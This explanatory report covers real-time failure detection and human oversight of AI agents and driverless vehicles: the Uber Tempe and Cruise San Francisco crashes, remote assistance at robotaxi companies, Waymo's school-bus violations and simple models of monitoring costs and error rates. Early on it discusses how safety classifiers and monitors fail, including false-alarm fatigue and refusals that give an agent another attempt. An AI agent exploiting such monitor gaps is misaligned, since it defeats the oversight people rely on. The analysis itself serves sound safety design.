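Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes a way to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. Its authors come from universities, civil society and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. They define real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or refers the case to a human. They argue that an agent needs more of this monitoring when its actions have higher stakes or are harder to reverse, and when its design lets it do more, such as choose its own tools or keep memories between sessions.

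The egg purchase had low stakes but was hard to reverse, so a single enforced confirmation would have been enough. The Replit agent could alter a live business system and delete its data, which calls for stronger controls even though the data proved recoverable. The long-running model could choose many steps in pursuit of a goal, so checks on single actions were not enough. The proposal recommends layers of control before actions, during them and across steps, because no single control catches everything.

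Perhaps only a few actions need human review. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls by agents built on its models were irreversible. The estimate is rough because a model judged each call without seeing the rest of the session. It also counts calls rather than tools, so it can be far lower than Waghmare and Sufi's share of irreversible tools. If software could reliably identify the irreversible calls, a person could review them without answering a prompt every few minutes.

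Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose five actions in 10,000 are dangerous, and a classifier has auto mode's error rates. It would block about four of the five dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. About ten in eleven blocks would be false alarms, so a person who had to rule on every block would soon have a reason to approve them without checking. Sending refusals back to the agent first spares the person most of these decisions, but it also gives the agent another attempt.

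## Two self-driving car crashes: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

The engineers of Uber's experimental cars also worried about false alarms, so they built in a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid needless emergency stops. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the delay took up most of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Five years later, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over an injured woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the street while trying to pull over. Both cars recorded enough data for investigators to reconstruct the errors to fractions of a second, though nothing can be concluded from these crashes about the crash rates of today's fleets.

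### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat. At 9:58 pm, the car was travelling at about 44 mph when a woman began pushing her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the system classified her, in order.

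| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
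| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors tracked her until the crash, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of objects of that kind. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of her movement towards the car's lane. When she kept the label of vehicle or bicycle long enough for a new prediction, the software used the typical goal of such an object in a traffic lane, which was to continue along that lane.

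Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only if it had continuously labelled that person a pedestrian. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators trained for people crossing in the middle of a block.

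Deleting earlier answers helped the language models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but Uber's software deleted the object's measured positions, which would have been useful whatever it was.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency. Avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared, so the system began the one-second delay. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it started. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39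 mph.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off. Uber disabled them whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sources of commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it may be optimistic, but a British research centre's track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also showed that the factory system could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the impact speed.

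### Why the safety operator was not watching

The operator was the last safeguard because the factory braking was off and Uber's own braking was delayed. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had placed low in the centre console. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a crash. On the fatal pass, she looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact.

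The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Researchers have found this decline in performance, which occurs when a person does not monitor an automated system closely enough, in industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so improving a system can make its supervisor less reliable. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and each uneventful trip gave her another reason to believe looking away was harmless.

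A single crash can't show how much of her behaviour came from complacency and how much from a deliberate decision to break the rules. But between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators violating the same phone policy, even though supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the cameras inside the cars. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

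About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person had recorded unusual events, which a new tablet made simple enough for the operator in the driver's seat to do alone. But the change removed someone who could have helped watch the road and might have objected to the operator's phone use.

Vigilance studies measure what share of rare events a watcher detects and whether that share falls over time, much as Anthropic's test of permission prompts did. Takeover studies measure the time between a warning or hazard and the person's response. The Tempe car recorded a response time of three seconds about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system announced that it was disengaging and the operator took control. In the fatal emergency, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

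She therefore had to notice the pedestrian herself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian as the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The engineering firm Exponent's later analysis of the Cruise crash cites average response times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for hazards that attentive drivers expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds for unexpected hazards at night. An ordinary driver might therefore have slowed the car but still hit the pedestrian. A trained operator with a foot over the brake, as Uber required, could have been faster. But the studies behind these response times date from 1981 to 2003, and someone supervising a machine may need extra time to work out what it is doing.

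### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross in the middle of a block. It removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to soften an unavoidable impact. Volvo's safety systems stayed on, because Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command took priority. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the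 crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but had tested this only at low speed.

Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. As of November 2019, the state still did not review companies' safety plans before allowing tests, and the NTSB recommended that it start. The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, to require companies to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, and to evaluate them.

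### San Francisco: two collisions and a pull-over

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned two investigations of the San Francisco crash. Exponent studied the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel studied the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a state regulator, but with much of the engineering analysis redacted. Bryant Walker Smith's commentary for Stanford CIS (2024) criticises the redactions and describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. It is therefore harder for outsiders to check Exponent's explanation of the software than its account of the car's movements.

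On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian without braking as she crossed a street against the signal. The Cruise car was in the next lane, with no safety operator on board. Times in the table start at the Cruise car's first contact with her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
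| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel has run over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first contact, and that the Cruise car might not have avoided it either. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues instead that the car had several possible ways to avoid it. Some of Exponent's own figures support this. By its calculation, the car could have stopped in time if it had requested full braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, about two seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The Cruise car had detected both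 the Nissan and the pedestrian, but its planning did not account for the possibility that they might collide or that the collision could throw her into its lane, and it sped up slightly instead of braking.

After the contact, the software had to select one of two responses based on the severity of the collision. If it was severe, the car was to make an emergency stop and stay put. Otherwise, the car was to pull over to the outermost lane, away from moving traffic, and reach a minimal risk condition there, because staying put after a minor collision could expose passengers and other drivers to a second crash.

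The choice depended partly on where the impact had occurred, which the system estimated from the last tracked position of the object it had hit. Just before contact, the laser sensors used for this tracking detected little more than the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and selected the pull-over.

A second mistake allowed the car to move. It was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule would have let it stay, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for a stopping place further on. The car reached 7.7 mph during the pull-over. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected her legs only briefly and never tracked them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software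 treated as a fault in the vehicle.

### A safe rule with a false premise

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes the pull-over as something designed to enhance safety that went wrong because the car did not detect the person underneath. A simple calculation shows how much the rule depends on that information. Let q be the probability that someone is under the car, B the benefit of clearing the lane if nobody is, and H the harm of moving if somebody is. Moving is better on average only if

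(1 − q)B > qH, or q < B / (B + H).

If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, q must be below about one in 1,000. It may well be that low after a scrape with another car, but not after a frontal impact with a pedestrian. Cruise had a suitable rule for frontal impacts, but the car didn't apply it because it misidentified the location of the impact.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that the car could have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Instead, it paused for only a twentieth of a second, which gave a remote worker no time to intervene. Waiting would have blocked a lane for longer, but a blocked lane is usually easier to fix than an injury. Software agents run a similar risk when they retry a payment without checking whether the first one went through.

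A safety operator on board might also have prevented the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The bump would have alerted even a distracted driver. In Tempe, the distracted operator braked 0.7 seconds after the collision. A person in the car may therefore be more reliable at keeping it stopped after a crash than at spotting the danger beforehand, although two crashes are weak evidence for a general rule.

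### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees, including some who briefed officials that day, knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging unprompted, and officials asked about it in only one of four meetings.

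NHTSA received the full video within hours, but Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to the agency left out the dragging. Only the 30-day report included it. Journalists saw a version of the video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the first collision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the pull-over and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. But the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators or establish for certain which video the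 department had seen. Its finding on intent is therefore weaker than its finding that the written reports were incomplete, which anyone can check against the documents.

Cruise recalled its vehicles' software and halted its driverless service. 

Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior safety official or engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every future crash report, and that Cruise amend its reports as it learns more. The California Public Utilities Commission ordered the company to explain why it should not be penalized for providing incomplete information, and Cruise offered to settle.

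### Who was responsible

The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign blame. In Tempe, it listed the operator's inattention first, with Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, which drugs may have impaired. It is reasonable to hold both the operator responsible for watching television and Uber responsible for a design that relied on her alone, especially since the company already knew that other operators used their phones.

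In San Francisco, the police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault for the first collision. But that driver did not cause the Cruise car to move off again and drag the pedestrian. Exponent traced the dragging to Cruise's software and map. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* also criticises the decision to run a system still in development without a safety driver.

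It is also unclear what Cruise's remote assistance workers knew. In a Cruise employee's notes from interviews about a week after the crash, one worker recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps", and another had seen the car already pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* infers that the remote team seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately, while the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the two workers, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

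## Remote staff behind driverless vehicles

Outsiders also knew little about the remote staff of other driverless-vehicle companies until Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions to seven of them on 3 February 2026. He asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox who helps their vehicles remotely, where these people work and how often the vehicles need them. A day later, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote staff were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. All seven companies had replied by the end of March, but each withheld some of the information Markey had asked for.

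### One request for help

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares remote assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who give human drivers information and advice. Markey's office published the other companies' letters in the same file, where Motional described how a request works.

Suppose a Motional robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up and drop-off point. The car stops and sends a request to the company's centre in Las Vegas, with a view of its surroundings and a proposed plan. A staff member there can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked area. The car then checks the road again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it finds the manoeuvre safe. If it detects an object in the way, it stays where it is, whatever the staff member suggested. If remote advice cannot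 solve the problem, the car remains in a minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's cars also send requests when they could confidently continue alone. Each request goes to an available remote agent certified for that type of question, which may be as simple as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Answers take seconds on average. The automated driving system keeps control in the meantime, and in most cases it resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. In an example that Waymo gave Markey, a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, and the assistant suggested that it rejoin the road.

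### What the companies disclosed

The two tables combine the letters with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), for which the senator's staff sent the companies further questions. Latency here means the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote worker, excluding the time the worker takes to look and answer.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way latency | Vehicles per person |
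|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest | Michigan | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Not given |
| Motional | Approve or suggest | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | Advise | US, places not given | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given | Not given |
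| Waymo | Advise | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Not given |
| Zoox | Advise | US, places not given | Worst case 333 ms | Not given |

| Company | Licence | Training | Measures against fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | Courses, shadowing, supervised practice | Fatigue training and special time off; 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | US | Multi-day course, simulation, supervised work with live vehicles | 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked; check before each shift |
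| Motional | US, with a few exceptions for disability | About 60 days | None described |
| Nuro | US | Qualification programme | Fatigue programme, few details |
| Tesla | US, held for at least three years | Classroom, driving and simulated cases | 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | US or Philippine | Certification for each type of request; retraining every six months | Agents can log out when tired |
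| Zoox | Valid licence | Follows California's rules for remote staff | Regular breaks; supervisors watch performance |

Working conditions differ widely between companies. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's spend just under seven hours a day working on requests. Waymo scores its staff on handling time as well as correctness, and Motional tracks how long its staff take to resolve a request. Fast answers get cars moving again sooner, but pressure to be fast can make staff less careful.

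The licence requirement is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an American licence shows that someone knew the basic rules on the day of the test, not that they can understand an unfamiliar street through a camera within seconds. Markey's office objects that about half of Waymo's agents have never had to pass an American driving test. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and reserves the more complex work, such as responding to collisions, for a team based entirely in the US.

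About 70 agents on duty support Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). That averages around 43 vehicles per agent, but the agents share one pool of requests rather than each watching a fixed group, and some of the vehicles may be parked.

### The missing number

None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles request help. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge how many staff a fleet needs, how often staff make mistakes or how much of the difficult driving depends on human judgment.

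The staffing calculation is simple. If N vehicles are on the road, each sends r requests an hour and a request takes m minutes to answer, the average number of people busy at any moment is

N × r × m / 60.

If a fleet has 1,000 vehicles and each request for help takes half a minute, about eight remote staff are busy on average when each vehicle makes one request per hour, and 50 are busy when each makes six. Demand rises above these averages when many vehicles request help at once, as they did during San Francisco's power outage in December 2025.

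Waymo's other figures set a rough upper limit on the staff time it uses per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. With 400,000 weekly rides, that is less than two minutes per ride, including the time agents spend waiting for requests. This is too little time for agents to drive the cars remotely, but enough for a short request on every trip, so requests could still be common.

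May Mobility argues that request rates would mislead the public because companies count requests differently and the software changes quickly. Waymo says that the raw number is unimportant, since its vehicles resolve most requests themselves, and that competitors could learn from it. Waymo's first point is reasonable, but Markey also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. That number would exclude requests the vehicle resolved itself, and Waymo withheld it too.

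Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. Its cars have probably become better at passing such obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions has fallen.

### Why remote driving is harder than giving advice

A remote driver's mistake directly affects how the car moves, while a remote assistant's wrong answer does so only if the automated driving system acts on it. The remote driver also has to work from video that is always slightly delayed, and each command reaches the car slightly late.

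During a half-second connection delay, a car travels 2.2 metres at 10 mph and 8.9 metres at 40 mph. The remote driver's reaction time adds to this distance. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and press the brake, a car at 40 mph travels about 27 metres before it begins to slow down, or about 36 metres with the connection delay included.

Besides delay, remote operators face heavier mental workload, trouble judging speed, acceleration and depth, and a lack of sound, according to *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of operator interfaces. Better equipment can help with some of these. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes remote driving stations with a 360-degree view, a steering wheel, pedals and a headset for sounds from outside the vehicle. The company Vay has run remote driving on public roads in Las Vegas, Hamburg and Berlin, according to *Identification and Classification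 of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025). Remote driving still depends heavily on the connection.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. The office criticises Waymo because signals take 100 milliseconds longer to reach its overseas staff than its American staff. But if a remote worker needs several seconds to review the scene and answer, another tenth of a second adds little. The larger danger is that the scene changes during those seconds. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), the robotics professor Missy Cummings describes a Waymo worker who told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow in the video, although it had already turned red on the street.

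### Tesla's remotely driven crashes

Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may drive a car directly only as a last resort, to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. They can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph, and software then limits them to 10 mph. The company also checks connection quality before accepting commands.

When Tesla sent this answer on 26 March 2026, at least two of its cars in Austin, Texas, had already crashed while being driven remotely. Markey had asked Tesla to describe any crash in which remote assistance played a part, but Tesla left out that question and cited trade secrets for its omissions. The details became public in May, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither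 car had a passenger, but each had a safety monitor on board.

In July 2025, a Tesla's automated driving system failed to move the car forward, so the safety monitor requested help. A remote operator took control, gradually sped up and steered towards the left side of the street. The car went over the kerb and hit a metal fence. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) gives the speed as 8 mph and reports an injury that did not require hospital treatment.

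In January 2026, another safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took over while the car was stopped and drove straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site. According to the crash report quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, the car was travelling at about 9 mph and scraped its left front fender and tyre.

Both speeds were below Tesla's limit of 10 mph, which probably kept the damage small but did not prevent either collision. At 8 or 9 mph, a car travels about two metres during a half-second delay, enough to matter beside a fence. Either operator may also have misjudged the distance, and neither description establishes whether delay or misjudgment was the cause.

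A third crash followed in Houston in May 2026. A remote operator was helping a car out of a dead-end road when it entered a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt. Allowing only very low speeds makes such mistakes less harmful, but the operator still could not see what was in the grass.

Electrek notes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true however well the operators drove, because crash reports cover only crashes. Three crashes would be alarming if operators had taken over 30 times, but might not be if they had taken over 30,000 times. Tesla has not published the number of takeovers, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate.

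Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can use the tool to prompt the car to move a short distance at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### Who is responsible for safety

The companies mainly argue that the vehicle does all the driving and must be safe without a connection. Aurora says a truck whose request goes unanswered should be able to pull off the freeway by itself. Zoox says its robotaxis would not follow advice that conflicts with what they detect, as could happen if a remote worker had seen old images. On this view, remote assistance helps a vehicle finish its trip, and latency cannot cause a crash because the vehicle does not rely on a remote worker to avoid one.

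Waymo has had this arrangement audited by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance centres and confirmed that Waymo's practices matched the industry's guidance, including the distinction it draws between assistance and remote driving. An industry consortium wrote the guidance, and Aurora led the work on its definitions.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, disputes this distinction. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he argues that people who decide whether a light is red or whether a car may pass a school bus are performing parts of the driving task. He would divide the staff by what they do, for example into drivers, supervisors who watch the system, and "deciders" who respond to its queries. Under this division, a person can have a safety role without steering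 the vehicle. An audit against the industry's guidance cannot settle this objection, because he objects to the guidance itself.

A vehicle can reject a wrong answer from remote staff only if it can recognise the error. It can reject a path with a cyclist in it because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But if it asks whether a school bus is loading children because it cannot tell, it cannot independently check the reply. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin followed a wrong answer and passed a stopped school bus. The companies' claim is therefore most convincing for physical obstacles and least convincing for questions about what a scene means, which are a good reason to involve a human.

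A vehicle that is safe without a connection can still block a road when it stops. *When Stopping Fails* found that in many past incidents, emergency workers had to contact the remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand.

Even pulling over after a collision can cause harm, as happened with a Cruise car in San Francisco. Waymo told Markey that alerts about a possible collision should reach its staff in roughly 100 milliseconds, but that its cars are designed to pull over with or without human confirmation. It did not explain how a car would first make sure nobody was underneath.

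Markey accepts that remote assistance may be a useful backup, but in a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, he objects that companies promote their vehicles as fully autonomous while hiding how much they rely on people (Markey, 2026). Members of both parties have raised concerns about the overseas staff, including the Republican representative Buddy Carter, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

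Cummings goes further and calls remote operation a critical safety system. A former Navy pilot, she compares it with the early years of military drones, when confusing controls, poor training and delayed signals contributed to errors. Drone crews had more direct control than Waymo's assistants do, so the comparison fits Tesla's remote driving better than Waymo's remote advice. She also warns that staff can become bored when little happens and then receive more requests than they can handle in an emergency, which applies to both kinds of work.

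Remote staff who wait for requests instead of watching a screen continuously avoid some of that boredom, but they enter each situation without having seen how it developed. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, match known human limitations to different remote tasks and ask under what conditions remote operation should be allowed at all. That question is more useful than whether every company should keep its staff within a set distance, because watching, advising and driving go wrong in different ways.

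### Rules on remote operation

When Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026, the US had no federal standard for remote assistance. No national rule limited latency or the number of vehicles each person could assist, or set staff qualifications. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on a bill with enforceable rules.

NHTSA has, however, set conditions for one company, Zoox, which builds its own robotaxis and operates them under an exemption from the agency. The exemption expressly permits remote guidance and sets requirements for training and reporting. Those conditions could serve as a model, but they do not bind the other six companies. California has its own training requirements for remote staff.

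In January 2026, a United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems. The regulation would require manufacturers to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system is safe. The draft then went to the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it in June.

The UK has gone furthest in deciding who is responsible. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. A company that runs vehicles with no responsible person on board will need an operator's licence and will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey.

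The Act also defines autonomous travel differently from the American companies. A vehicle is not travelling autonomously if someone is controlling it, or is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company therefore could not meet the British test by having a remote driver watch constantly, even if that driver never touched the controls.

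## A wrong answer from a remote assistant: the Austin school bus

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms extended from the driver's side. Under Texas law, approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped while a bus shows these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

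According to the NTSB's preliminary report, three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The stopped Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote staff. A fourth passenger vehicle passed, this time in the lane to the Waymo car's right, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a passenger vehicle behind it did the same.

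No crash occurred. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published them in March. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but the NTSB does not report that connection in its account.

### Violations before and after the software change

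The federal investigation began with a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it near students getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely.

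The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had already recorded school bus violations by Waymo vehicles. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the district's first 19 videos between 19 August and 14 November. In one case, according to a letter from the district, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

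Waymo traced the problem to a conflict between staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of its way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, the cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a bus was blocking it and should move on. The remedy gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the corrected software by 17 November.

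Waymo linked 12 citations to this defect. Austin had recorded 19 violations in roughly the same period, so some of those violations may have had another cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, so the problem may be older than the August release.

Austin ISD complained that five of its 19 cases came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. But Waymo did not finish installing the updates until 17 November, so the cars involved may not have had them yet. These five cases are better evidence that the assurance was premature than that the updates failed.

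The later cases are harder to excuse. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total number of illegal passes in Austin at 24 by mid-January. The NTSB then added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the agency keeps the total confidential. A query is also not a finding that the fix failed.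 But if NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early cases, at least 20 others must have come later, far more than the five or so that Austin had reported by mid-January.

### Mistakes by the software and by the assistant

In the cases that Waymo linked to the recalled defect, the car's own software decided to move off, and the recall report does not mention remote staff. On 12 January, the car moved off after a remote assistant had answered a query from the software. The remedy, as Waymo described it, changed how the software weighs the factors in its own decision to move. Even if the remedy works as intended, a car could still move off after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer.

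The NTSB also lists an incident on 14 January, when a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the car contacted a remote assistant in that incident or the one on 25 March. Until investigators establish this, the incidents after November cannot show how much of the remaining problem comes from the software and how much from the human check.

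### When a human check lowers the error rate

Suppose an agent refers a share f of its cases to a person and decides the rest itself. It errs at rate c on the cases it keeps. On the referred cases, the agent would err at rate a if it had to decide alone, and the person errs at rate h. The overall error rates are

agent alone: (1 − f)c + fa

agent with human check: (1 − f)c + fh.

The check lowers the error rate by f(a − h), so it helps only if h is smaller than a. The term (1 − f)c, which represents the agent's confident mistakes, is the same in both lines because the person never sees those cases.

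In this invented example, a fleet meets 10,000 stopped buses. Its cars refer 1,000 of them to remote staff and misjudge 0.1% of the other 9,000.

| Who decides the referred cases | Error rate on them | Mistakes on 1,000 referred cases | Mistakes on 9,000 other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car | 10% | 100 | 9 | 109 |
| A careful assistant | 2% | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| A hurried assistant | 15% | 150 | 9 | 159 |
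| A perfect assistant | 0% | 0 | 9 | 9 |

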